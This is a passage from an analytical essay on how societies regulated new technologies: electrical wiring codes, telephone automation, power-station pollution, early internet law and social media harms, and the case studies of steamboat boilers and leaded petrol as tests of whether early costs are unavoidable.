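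An 1884 New York State law required companies in the state's largest cities to bury their wires, but most ignored it. In April 1888 a broken wire hanging over a New York City street killed a boy. Two months later Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, wrote to a newspaper demanding that the law limit alternating current to 300 volts. The limit would have ruined George Westinghouse, whose company sent out alternating current at about 1,000 volts and reduced the voltage near the customer. Edison's rival system supplied direct current at about 110 volts through buried cables, which was safer but too expensive over long distances. Brown later killed dogs with alternating current at public demonstrations, with help from Edison's laboratory.

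On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a Western Union lineman in New York, was killed when he touched a telegraph wire that had come into contact with a high-voltage line. His body hung in the wires over a busy street while thousands of people watched. Newspapers printed headlines such as "Electric Wire Slaughter", and some New Yorkers refused to have doorbell wires in their homes. The mayor ordered the dangerous wires taken down. The lighting companies sued to stop him, but in December the court let the city go ahead. Most of the city's electric lighting was off for part of that winter, and people celebrated the New Year by gaslight and candlelight.

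Edison's advice was self-interested. He wrote that burying high-voltage wires would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops, and he wanted to ban alternating current, calling such currents "as unnecessary as they are dangerous". Gas companies also encouraged the panic, although gas lamps caused more fires and deaths than electric ones. Neither got its way for long. Alternating current became the standard, and New York put its wires underground, though the city began enforcing a sensible law that was already five years old only after a public death. If lawmakers had followed Brown, they would have outlawed the cheapest way of sending power over a distance to remove a danger that burial and better insulation could greatly reduce.

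### Insurers write the rules

Fire insurers had acted earlier, because they paid for fire damage. By one often-quoted count, 65 New England textile mills with electric lighting had 23 fires in six months. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurance companies, issued rules for installing electric light. Insurers charged less to cover buildings that followed such rules and used approved products. In 1882 British engineers published their own rules for preventing electrical fires, which developed into today's British wiring regulations.

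Electrical products also had to be tested for safety. William Merrill, an electrical inspector who had come to Chicago to examine the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair, opened a small testing laboratory there the next year with insurers' money, which became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1898 it published a list of approved devices and fittings, and its mark still appears on electrical goods across the United States.

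By the mid-1890s American insurers and engineers were using several rival codes, so wiring that satisfied one inspector might fail with another. Insurers, engineers and electrical companies met in 1896 to reconcile the codes, drawing on foreign rules as well. Their work produced the National Electrical Code of 1897, which many cities and states later made law.

Private rules suited electrical fires because insurers lost money when bad wiring started a fire, saw claims from thousands of buildings, and could change their rules without waiting for a legislature. Owners saved money by obeying. Mechanical engineers later took a similar approach when they wrote a code for steam boilers. Insurers also charged less where electrification made a building safer. Belts between floors had needed holes through the ceilings, which let fire spread, and Devine reports that many manufacturers paid lower premiums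 after they switched to group drive and closed the holes. It is hard to say how many fires the code prevented, because wires and fuses were improving anyway and electric light was replacing gas.

Enforcing the code through insurers had limits even for wiring. The code had no legal force, so it bound a builder only where an insurer or a government insisted on it. Premiums gave an uninsured owner no reason to follow it. Fire insurers also had little reason to care about overhead lines, because they didn't pay when a lineman or a passer-by died. In New York, the mayor and the courts had to act on those lines. In 1913 the federal Bureau of Standards began work on a separate safety code for power lines and the people who worked on them.

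State regulation came after the private rules and dealt mostly with other matters. Beginning with New York and Wisconsin in 1907, states set up commissions to supervise power companies' prices and service. The companies had reason to welcome this, because it largely freed them from the differing demands of town governments. David and Wright think the change helped attract investment to large regional networks, whose falling prices then sped up the electrification of factories.

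### The operators and the dial

Electrical machinery also replaced workers, including telephone operators, a group economists can follow closely. In 1920 these operators, who connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard, made up about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company and the country's largest employer, did not hire Black operators until after 1940. In 1919 AT&T began replacing its local operators with dial telephones and automatic switches, city by city. By 1930, 32 per cent of its telephones had dials, and by 1940, 60 per cent did.

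In smaller cities the change usually happened on a single day, which makes it unusually easy to study. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, took the dates from company archives and a search of more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They used census records to compare about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Women often changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that relatives and genealogists had posted online to trace about 27,000 operators to the next census, ten years later. They compared most of these operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

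Operators in the cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a reduction of about a third. Among those who had been over 25, the chance of having any paid job fell by about 7 points. Operators who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations typically paid about 5 per cent less than those of former operators in cities that had kept manual switchboards. Many women left paid work as they got older anyway, so these averages understate the loss to a woman who wanted to make a career of the job.

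A less representative Women's Bureau survey, published in 1933, included 78 women who had lost operating jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs elsewhere, for example in shops, offices and factories, and 27 had no work. Many of those who found jobs had been unemployed first and earned less than before.

Women who grew up after the switch did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, but the share of young women with jobs hardly changed. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points. Most of the extra secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as evidence of new work.

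The result is encouraging, but the employment estimate is imprecise enough that employment could have fallen by as much as the number of operating jobs lost. The new jobs were also slightly worse on average, since typical pay in the occupations of young working women fell by about 1 per cent, and by about 2 per cent for those under 21. The local economy adjusted less well in manufacturing towns and during the Great Depression, when there was less demand for young women's work.

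AT&T needed two or three years to prepare each switch, and up to 40 per cent of its operators left every year. At that rate, nearly two-thirds of a switchboard's staff would have left within two years without any dismissals, though the women who stayed longest had the most to lose.

Electricity had a larger effect on men's work, and in some ways a better one. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2020) studied American counties between 1910 and 1940. Companies tended to build power lines where industry was already growing, so simply comparing counties with and without lines would have been misleading. The paper instead used the slopes and rivers that made some places suitable for hydroelectric dams, because those places were more likely to get high-voltage lines for reasons that had little to do with their economies.

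Electrification raised the share of men working as operatives, or semi-skilled factory hands, by 3.5 percentage points in the average county and lowered the share who were farmers by 2.9 points. By this estimate, it accounts for more than half of the national growth in operatives and about a quarter of the decline in farmers. Better-paid factory work drew many men off the land, but the census figures leave out women and don't show how many farmers left by choice.

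Cheaper electricity could lead to job losses when demand was weak. Morin studied concrete plants during the Depression and found that it reduced their demand for labour without raising output.

### Power stations and infant deaths

American electricity production grew sevenfold between 1938 and 1962, mostly from burning more coal. Power companies used 15 per cent of the country's coal in 1938 and 54 per cent in 1962. Their chimneys were low by later standards, and the companies did little about the smoke except build some of the larger stations farther from towns.

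Smoke from coal-fired power stations killed infants, but the electricity they generated saved others. Clay, Lewis and Severnini (2016), in *Canary in a Coal Mine*, tried to measure both effects together. They compared infant deaths in counties within 30 miles of a new station with those in counties 30 to 90 miles away, before and after it opened. On average, an operating station added 0.6 infant deaths per 1,000 births, an increase of 2.1 per cent, or three more deaths a year in a county with 5,000 annual births.

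New power stations raised infant deaths significantly in counties where many homes already had electricity, but had no significant effect where few homes did, because the benefits of electricity roughly made up for the smoke. A farm family without electricity used about 1,400 gallons of well water a week and spent more than ten hours fetching it. An electric pump brought water indoors, which made it easier to wash hands, bottles and nappies, and an electric cooker replaced a stove that filled the kitchen with coal or wood smoke. In counties with little electricity, new generating capacity lowered infant deaths where most families had cooked with coal. Hydroelectric dams, which supplied power without smoke, also reduced infant deaths.

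As electricity spread, the benefits of new coal-fired capacity shrank relative to its harm. Before 1950 additional capacity was associated with fewer infant deaths, and after 1950 with more. Similarly, within individual places, capacity added during the first ten years of a power station's operation lowered infant deaths, and capacity added later raised them. Another power station polluted the air as much as the first, but by then most homes nearby already had electric light and running water. Rents rose near new capacity where electricity was scarce and fell where it was common, so residents seem to have noticed the trade-off.

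Some of the comparison counties probably got electricity from the new stations too, which would make these figures overstate the harm. When Clay and colleagues left out the counties between 30 and 60 miles away, the estimated harm was somewhat smaller. But they counted only infants, so they missed any harm to adults' hearts and lungs.

Most of the harm after 1950 came from how companies generated electricity, and they could have done it more cleanly. Clay and colleagues estimated the effect of taller chimneys, fabric filters that catch soot, and earlier construction of dams, all of which were available at the time. Each would have cost less than $1 million per infant life saved, roughly the value of a life that economists infer from the extra pay workers then demanded for dangerous jobs.

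Private standards could not replace law in controlling smoke from power stations. A fire insurer could make a factory owner pay for bad wiring because the insurer would otherwise pay for the fire. Families downwind of a power station had no such contract with the power company, and no insurer lost money when their children fell ill. The companies saved money by not treating the smoke, and they did little about it until Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1963. They began experimenting with scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gases, only in the late 1960s.

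## What followed from letting the internet grow first and regulating it later?

Governments decided in advance to hold back from regulating the internet and wrote down their reasons, whereas American power companies polluted for decades because no legislature had yet made them stop. Between 1996 and 2000 the United States and the European Union shielded online companies from much of the liability that publishers bear and promised to let them start without asking permission. Stricter rules on privacy, platform design and children's accounts came about twenty years later.

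### Three decisions, 1996 to 2000

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service with message boards, could be liable for a user's posts accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. The court reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher because it removed offensive posts. An earlier court had ruled that CompuServe, a rival that removed nothing, was not liable, so a company took on more legal risk by removing posts than by ignoring them.

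Congress reversed this in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act. No court may treat an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posts, and a service that removes objectionable material in good faith is not liable for doing so. The protection does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. In the law, now codified as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, Congress said that online services had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation" and that it wanted to keep it that way. It also wanted companies to develop filters for parents. EFF (2025), a digital rights group that defends the law, adds that Congress knew no service could review every user's speech.

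Courts read Section 230's protection broadly. In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The posts listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them, and he received a flood of abusive calls and death threats. He told the company, which was slow to act, and then sued. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim even though the company had known about the posts.

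In July 1997 the Clinton White House published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which told governments to let the private sector lead, to avoid new taxes and tariffs, and to act only where necessary, for example against fraud. President Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow these principles. His officials argued that the technology was changing so fast that rules would probably be out of date before they took effect. They also feared that other governments would regulate first, and wanted to act before they did. On privacy, they preferred industry self-regulation but said they would reconsider if it failed. They were most worried about data collected from children, where they warned that "government action may be required".

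The European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000) was mainly meant to let a company established in one member state serve customers in all the others. It barred governments from requiring online companies to get authorisation before they started, and from making them monitor everything their users posted. But it protected a company that hosted users' material only if it did not know the material was illegal, or removed it quickly once it knew, so Zeran would have had a much better case under that rule.

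### The value of free services

Most online services are free, so national income statistics miss most of what people gain from them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, tried to measure this gain by finding out how much people would have to be paid to give a service up. They offered a representative sample of American Facebook users a choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $1,000. To give respondents good reason to answer honestly, they carried out one in every 200 respondents' choices and checked that those who took the money had stayed off the site. The median user needed about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a real fall.

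To value whole categories of service, researchers used cheaper surveys in which no money changed hands, and collected almost 65,000 answers. In 2017 the median American wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for online maps, $1,173 for video and $322 for social media.

The post *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the search figure hard to believe. Another survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, from the same research, supports that doubt. It asked people to pick the best and worst from sets of possible losses. On average, they ranked a year without search engines as less bad than earning $1,000 less, and a year without any internet as less bad than earning $5,000 less. Yet the median payments people demanded for giving up the eight categories of services add up to more than $32,000.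 People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and the choice to give up search was hypothetical. The two surveys agree well on which services matter most but not on how much they are worth. Even at the lower values, many people get hundreds of dollars' worth of search a year for free.

A larger difficulty is that each person decided alone, while everybody else stayed online. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students about four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, under three conditions:

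| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a student needs to leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a student needs if the other participants are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a student would pay for all participants at the university to leave, including the student | $24 | $6 |

Part of the $55 reflects the harm of being the only one who misses out, which TikTok's popularity creates, but the usual method would count the whole amount as TikTok's benefit to the student. Bursztyn and colleagues call a product that people use but wish did not exist a product market trap. They found no sign of such a trap for a maps app.

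The students' answers were not fully consistent. On the payment questions, 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on its existence, but only 33 per cent said they preferred a world without it when asked directly. For Instagram, the shares were 46 and 57 per cent respectively. Students are also unusually exposed to what their classmates are doing, and some of the researchers founded a company that helps groups take time off social media together. The experiment is still good evidence that the money people would accept to give up social media overstates its value, perhaps greatly. It casts much less doubt on the value of search, email or maps, which make up most of the measured gain.

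### Craigslist and local newspapers

Some online services imposed costs on people who never used them. Craigslist, a website for mostly free classified advertisements, started in San Francisco in 1995 and spread city by city. Around 2000, American newspapers earned about 30 per cent of their revenue from classifieds, according to *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025).

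Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, used Craigslist's uneven spread to separate its effect on newspapers from the internet's other effects. They followed more than 1,500 papers and compared those that had relied heavily on classifieds with those that had not, before and after Craigslist reached their counties between 1995 and 2009. The papers that had relied heavily on classifieds cut managers and newsroom staff, including the editors who covered politics, while sports and entertainment writers were largely unaffected. Mentions of the candidates in local congressional races fell by an average of 12 per cent. Readership also fell, especially among people most interested in politics. In the affected places, fewer voters split their ticket between parties, and more ideologically extreme candidates stood for Congress and did well.

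Most of the money newspapers lost was a gain to somebody else. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated in 2014 that Craigslist saved classified advertisers about $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. In a cost-benefit analysis, that is mainly a transfer from newspaper owners to advertisers. The net loss was in political reporting, which had also benefited people who never bought a newspaper, because their neighbours were better informed when choosing representatives. Advertisers had funded this reporting without intending to, and nobody offered to replace their money when they left.

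Light early regulation helped Craigslist a little. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the site from a lawsuit over discriminatory housing advertisements, for which a newspaper would have been liable. But a free, searchable site would probably have beaten newspaper classifieds under any liability rule. A government that wanted to save the local political reporting those classifieds had helped fund would have had to pay for it some other way, and regulating Craigslist would have been a clumsy substitute.

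### Facebook at the colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and expanded to other colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin matched the dates on which it reached 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national survey of students' health. If students at colleges that already had Facebook reported a larger decline in mental health between two surveys than students at colleges still waiting for it, the difference is an estimate of Facebook's effect, provided that mental health at the colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel. The estimate is not distorted if some colleges always had more anxious students or if one year was bad for everybody.

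After Facebook arrived at a college, an index of poor mental health among students rose by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 per cent of the typical effect of losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to an increase in depression from 25 to 27 students in every 100. More students also reported that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The effects were largest among students whose age, sex and similar traits already put them at risk, and in that group depression diagnoses and antidepressant use also rose. The effects were also larger among students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, which suggests that the harm came from comparing their own lives with those of others.

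Braghieri and colleagues also estimate that Facebook's arrival accounts for about 24 per cent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, but they describe the assumptions behind this figure as relatively strong. Their main estimate is more reliable, though it applies to college students using a simple early website, so it does not show how TikTok affects thirteen-year-olds.

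### Objections to the claim of widespread harm

Many psychologists think critics of social media have claimed far more than the evidence supports. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Even that association could arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. In 2023 a committee of the U.S. National Academies concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level. Results also differ between platforms. *Cross-platform- and subgroup-differences in the well-being effects of Twitter, Instagram, and Facebook* found that, across American regions, more searches for Facebook or Twitter predicted higher well-being, while more searches for Instagram predicted lower.

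In experiments, paying people to stay off social media has produced small benefits. In the largest, Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 35,000 American users of Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. They paid roughly a quarter of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to deactivate for one week. Emotional state improved more in the six-week group than in the one-week group, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

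These experiments probably miss part of the harm, because paying one person to leave social media does not bring back a social life in which nobody else is online, and it may make that person feel excluded. Braghieri and colleagues measured the effect of a whole college joining, which is closer to what a society would want to know, and even their estimate is modest for the average student. The evidence supports a small average harm that falls more heavily on vulnerable young people, but not the claim that social media caused most of the rise in their distress.

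### What the late rules did

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. It also lets people see and delete what companies hold about them, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

In 2022 Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors published a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps left the store around the time GDPR took effect, and in the following quarters the number of new apps fell by half. Most of the apps that left had few users. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers can rarely tell in advance which app will become popular. In a hypothetical case where one new app in a thousand succeeds and the number launched falls from 100,000 to 50,000, users may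 never see up to 50 apps that would have become popular. Using an economic model, Janssen and colleagues estimated that in the long run GDPR cuts users' total benefit from apps by about a third.

That estimate leaves out the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. Google was also clearing low-quality apps out of its store in those years, and because GDPR affected developers everywhere, there was no unaffected group of apps for comparison. The size of the fall is therefore less certain than its direction. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that in the week after GDPR took effect, websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers. The market for those suppliers also became more concentrated, with Google gaining market share, although the law was intended to restrain large collectors of data.

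The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the liability rules of 2000 and added new duties. Platforms must explain how their recommendations work. Those with at least 45 million users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce the risks they create. In December 2025 the European Commission issued the first fine under the act, €120 million against X, partly because the platform's paid blue ticks misled users about who had been verified. Such fines can change how a platform labels accounts, but they are little evidence of whether its users are better off.

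Australia went further. Since 10 December 2025, large social media companies there have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for companies and none for children or parents. In January 2026 the country's online safety regulator reported that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. The law had quickly changed what companies did, but this total doesn't show how many children stopped using social media. Many had several accounts, some of them idle, and a child can open a new one with a false age or borrow an older sibling's. The regulator has also begun a longer study of children and their parents, which will be a better guide to the law's effects on sleep, friendships and mental health.

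If the idea of a trap applies in that study, a limit on a whole class should help children more than a parent's ban on one child would, because nobody is left out. But if half the class evades the limit, the children who obey it are left out and could end up worse off than before. Enforcement therefore matters more here than for most safety rules, where each person who complies is safer whether or not others do.

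### Two readings of the record

Defenders of permissionless innovation, the view that people should be free to try new things without prior approval, credit the internet's gains to early regulatory restraint. They have a fair case against licensing. Nobody in 1997 could have predicted which of the thousands of new websites would matter, and the apps study suggests that even a rule about data can reduce the number of newcomers. The main early attempt to regulate online content also failed. The 1996 act that contained Section 230 made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, and the Supreme Court struck down that provision in June 1997 because it also restricted speech between adults.

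The case for blanket immunity is weaker. Section 230 matters most to services built on users' posts, such as social media, and those account for a small part of the value in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' surveys. Search engines rely on it too, but Europeans use the same search engines under a rule that requires companies to act once they know of illegal material. The comparison is imperfect because most of those companies developed under American law before they served Europe, but it suggests that American courts could have given Zeran a remedy with little loss to everyone else.

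According to the opposite reading, regulatory restraint let harms become so established that later rules could reverse them only with great difficulty. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described the dilemma that a technology is easiest to change before anybody knows its effects. This dilemma fits social media better than newspapers. By the time researchers had measured the effects of Facebook and TikTok, leaving the platforms had become hard for individual users. The lost newsroom jobs are also hard to restore, but stricter internet law would probably not have saved them.

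Waiting is hardest to defend in the case of children's data, because the Clinton White House had identified the problem in 1997. A year later Congress passed a law requiring websites to get parents' consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. An early version of the bill had also covered teenagers up to 16. Most platforms just asked users to state their age, and thirteen became the usual minimum age for social media, although Congress had chosen it for privacy reasons years before such platforms existed. More than twenty years after the children's law, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, although officials had said in 1997 that they would reconsider if self-regulation failed. The EU's directive at least required a review every two years, but lawmakers there did not change its liability rules until 2022. Holding back was reasonable in the 1990s given what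 people knew then, but most governments were still holding back in the 2010s, when people knew much more.

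## Are the early costs of a new technology unavoidable?

Defenders of the internet's early freedom often rely on a broader argument, that early harm is part of the price of any important technology. Its steps are:

1. People can discover some of a technology's harms only by using it.
2. Delay also costs lives and income, because people go without the benefits in the meantime.
3. The gains from past technologies far outweighed the harms.
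4. Therefore, societies must accept the early costs of a new technology.

The premises support accepting only some early costs, but the conclusion goes further. To justify all the costs people have borne, an advocate would also have to show that nobody could have prevented them without losing the gains. Steamboat boilers and leaded petrol are good tests, because historians know when people first warned about each and what alternatives they had.

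### The case for trial and error

*Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, makes the fullest case that some early costs are unavoidable. In trial and error, people try something, make mistakes while the stakes are small, and correct them. Wildavsky contrasted this with "trial without error," a rule that nobody may try anything until its promoters have shown that it will do no harm. Nobody can show that without a trial, so the rule stops people from learning. He also thought that societies spend too much on guarding against particular dangers and too little on resilience, the ability to recover from dangers that nobody expected. Savings and good doctors would help a town recover from a flood or an epidemic, whereas a flood wall protects it only from floods.

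Wildavsky argued that caution can itself be dangerous. If a government bans a chemical with a small, well-understood risk, manufacturers may replace it with one that hardly anyone has studied, according to a summary of his work by Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers. Rules also cost money, which makes people poorer, and poorer people die younger. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* describes his resulting test, that a safety rule must prevent more deaths than it causes. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rule saves 20 lives and costs $600 million a year, and that each $20 million of lost income leads to one extra death. The rule would cause 30 deaths a year and fail the test.

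The $20 million figure is the weak point in that calculation. It is hard to measure because illness causes poverty as well as resulting from it, and because losing income harms a poor family more than a rich one. The same reasoning also counts against new technologies, because if lost income causes deaths, the power loom caused deaths among the weavers whose incomes it cut.

In April 1979, days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, Wildavsky (1979) denied in *Trial Without Error* that the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. But he accepted that societies should sometimes try to prevent large harms in advance (Contemporary Thinkers, *Aaron Wildavsky*). That exception is important for any technology whose mistakes could do great harm from the start.

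Adam Thierer applied similar reasoning to digital technology in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that anyone who wanted to stop a new technology should have to make a compelling case that it would cause serious harm, and that courts, competitors and users could deal with most problems as they appeared. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which Thierer co-wrote, extends the argument to artificial intelligence and criticizes a bill in Congress as one of the most radical proposals in American legislative history.

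The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published two statements of the position on 13 November 2026. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, cites history as evidence that technology makes lives better, the third premise. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, asks for light-touch rules that address the main concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation. So even Cato's writers accept some rules, and the disagreement is about which early harms are worth preventing.

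### Four kinds of cost

Early costs differ in whether anyone could have foreseen them and in what it would have taken to prevent them, but these differences are missing from the argument.

| Kind of cost | Example | What a society could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have foreseen it | Damage to the ozone layer from early refrigerants | Spread the technology more slowly and look for damage |
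| Foreseen but expensive to prevent | Explosions of cheaply built steamboat boilers | Pay for prevention, if the lives saved were worth it |
| Known and tolerated | Long hours for mill children before the Factory Acts | Make owners stop, or make them pay |
| Transfer from one group to another | Newspapers' loss of advertising to Craigslist | Compensate the losers out of the gains |

Only costs that nobody could have foreseen are strictly unavoidable. Chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants had such a cost. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, developed the first of them in 1928, and they replaced gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household when a refrigerator leaked. The new gases were neither toxic nor flammable, and would have passed any safety test of the time. Nobody knew that they would damage the ozone layer until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood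 Rowland worked it out in 1974. A rule that demanded evidence of harm would not have stopped Midgley in 1928, and one that demanded proof of safety would have kept the poisonous gases in use.

Only part of the ozone damage from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was unavoidable. The size of the damage depended on how much manufacturers had sold by 1974, when research first linked CFCs to ozone loss, and on how fast governments then acted. Governments did not agree to cut production until 1987.

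A cost that is expensive to prevent may still be worth accepting, but accepting it is a choice, and people can choose wrongly. If Allen is right that inequality was intrinsic to British growth, much of the workers' loss was a cost of this kind. A loss that is a transfer from one group to another can be avoided in a different way, because the winners can share their gains with the losers, as they could have done with the weavers.

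Comparing past gains with past harms has a similar weakness, because it compares totals. Suppose a technology brings gains worth 100 and harms worth 30, and a safety rule costing 5 would have prevented two-thirds of the harms. Society is better off by 70 without the rule and by 85 with it. The gains far outweigh the harms in both cases, so a large net gain is no evidence that society was right to do without the rule.

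### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries had to push shallow hulls against strong currents, so they used light, powerful engines that ran at high pressure. When a boiler burst, it scalded people, threw them into the river and could set off the boilers beside it. Contemporaries counted 2,563 deaths in 233 explosions across the United States between 1818 and 1848, while a modern recount by David Denault found 2,221 deaths (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*).

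People proposed remedies for steamboat boiler explosions early. In 1817, after explosions on nearby boats, a Philadelphia panel recommended regular boiler tests and a locked safety valve, which a crew could not hold shut to raise the pressure. The state legislature ignored the recommendations, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other western states followed, but each law covered only travel within that state. Federal safety laws came in 1838 and 1852.

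Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, reconstructed the risk on the western rivers for each year from 1825 to 1860. They divided the numbers of explosions and deaths by person-miles, the total miles travelled by all passengers and crew. The table groups their yearly figures into periods separated by the two laws.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
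|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 27 | 202 | 49 | 367 |
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

(The rates in the top row are probably somewhat too high, because the mileage given for 1830 is identical to that for 1828, which looks like a copying error.)

Deaths rose for decades even as each mile of travel became safer, because miles travelled grew faster than the risk per mile fell. This is how historians can draw opposite conclusions from the same record. John Burke argued in 1966 that leaving safety to owners had failed and that mounting deaths forced a reluctant Congress to regulate. Langlois and colleagues reply that the system was never out of control. Explosions per mile fell by about four-fifths between the late 1820s and the 1840s, which they credit mainly to many small improvements by craftsmen and to more concentrated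 ownership, which gave owners better reason to supervise their crews. On this point the evidence favours them and Wildavsky.

The 1838 US steamboat safety law had no measurable effect. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and boat owners paid them $5 per inspection. The law gave the inspectors no standards to apply. It also made a boiler explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

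The 1852 law was much stricter. It set up a federal inspection service that licensed engineers and tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Boats had to carry safety valves, one of them in a locked case, as the Philadelphia panel had recommended thirty-five years earlier. Langlois and colleagues calculated that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual rate was 2.2 in both years.

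Multiplying the projected rate by the miles people travelled gives about 131 explosions over the eight years, compared with the 47 that happened. Explosions in those years killed about 12 people each, so the difference is roughly 1,000 lives. On the earlier trend, the rivers would not have become as safe as they were in 1853 until about 1864. By this estimate, trial and error would probably have produced the same improvement without the law, but eleven years later. The estimate is rough because eight years of data cannot fully separate the law's effect from those of other changes in the 1850s, and better pumps and water gauges were already spreading.

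Some early explosions did come from ignorance. Many engineers believed that water in a hot boiler turned into hydrogen and blew up. In 1830, after about 60 people died on the *Helen McGregor*, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory. They learned more from a few tests than boatmen had from years of accidents, which usually destroyed the evidence. But the institute printed only 500 copies of the report, and confusion persisted on the rivers for another decade.

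Most of the deaths between the two laws are hard to blame on ignorance. Congress had the Franklin Institute's findings by 1838. In 1832, when most explosions happened at or near docks, it had already considered and rejected a bill against raising steam in a stopped boat without enough water. Other causes were expensive to remove. Bernhardt describes owners and boat builders who were short of cash and thought they couldn't afford wrought iron or a $150 safety device. Captains also had a sound reason to use high pressure, since a boat without enough power could hit rocks and its passengers could drown.

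The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat accidents of all kinds killed at most 7,000 people between 1807 and 1853, and he did not think this too many given what the boats did for the West. He was probably right about the boats as a whole. Whether it was worth doing without an annual water test is a much narrower question, which depends on how the 1,000 or so lives compare with the cost of the tests.

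The advocates can also draw a lesson from the 1852 law, because officials had to learn by trial and error too. The Treasury promoted the Evans Patent Safety Guard, an alarm that warned engineers of an overheated boiler when an alloy inside it melted. By 1855 hundreds of boats carried it. Engineers called it a humbug, it apparently worked badly, and it had gone out of use within about ten years of the law, though a useless alarm does far less damage than a bad boiler.

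### Leaded petrol

An earlier discovery of Midgley's did more harm than his refrigerants. In 1921 he found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to fuel stopped knocking, the rattle made when it ignites too early. Knocking wasted power and kept engineers from building more efficient engines. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a company to sell the additive under the name Ethyl.

In October 1924, five of the 49 people working with tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days, and 35 more had symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations. New York City and several other places banned the fuel. The company suspended sales in May 1925, when the Surgeon General called a conference. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, opposed the additive there. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had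 predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everybody would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A Standard Oil executive called the additive an apparent gift of God and asked whether industry should give up a certain benefit because of a possible danger.

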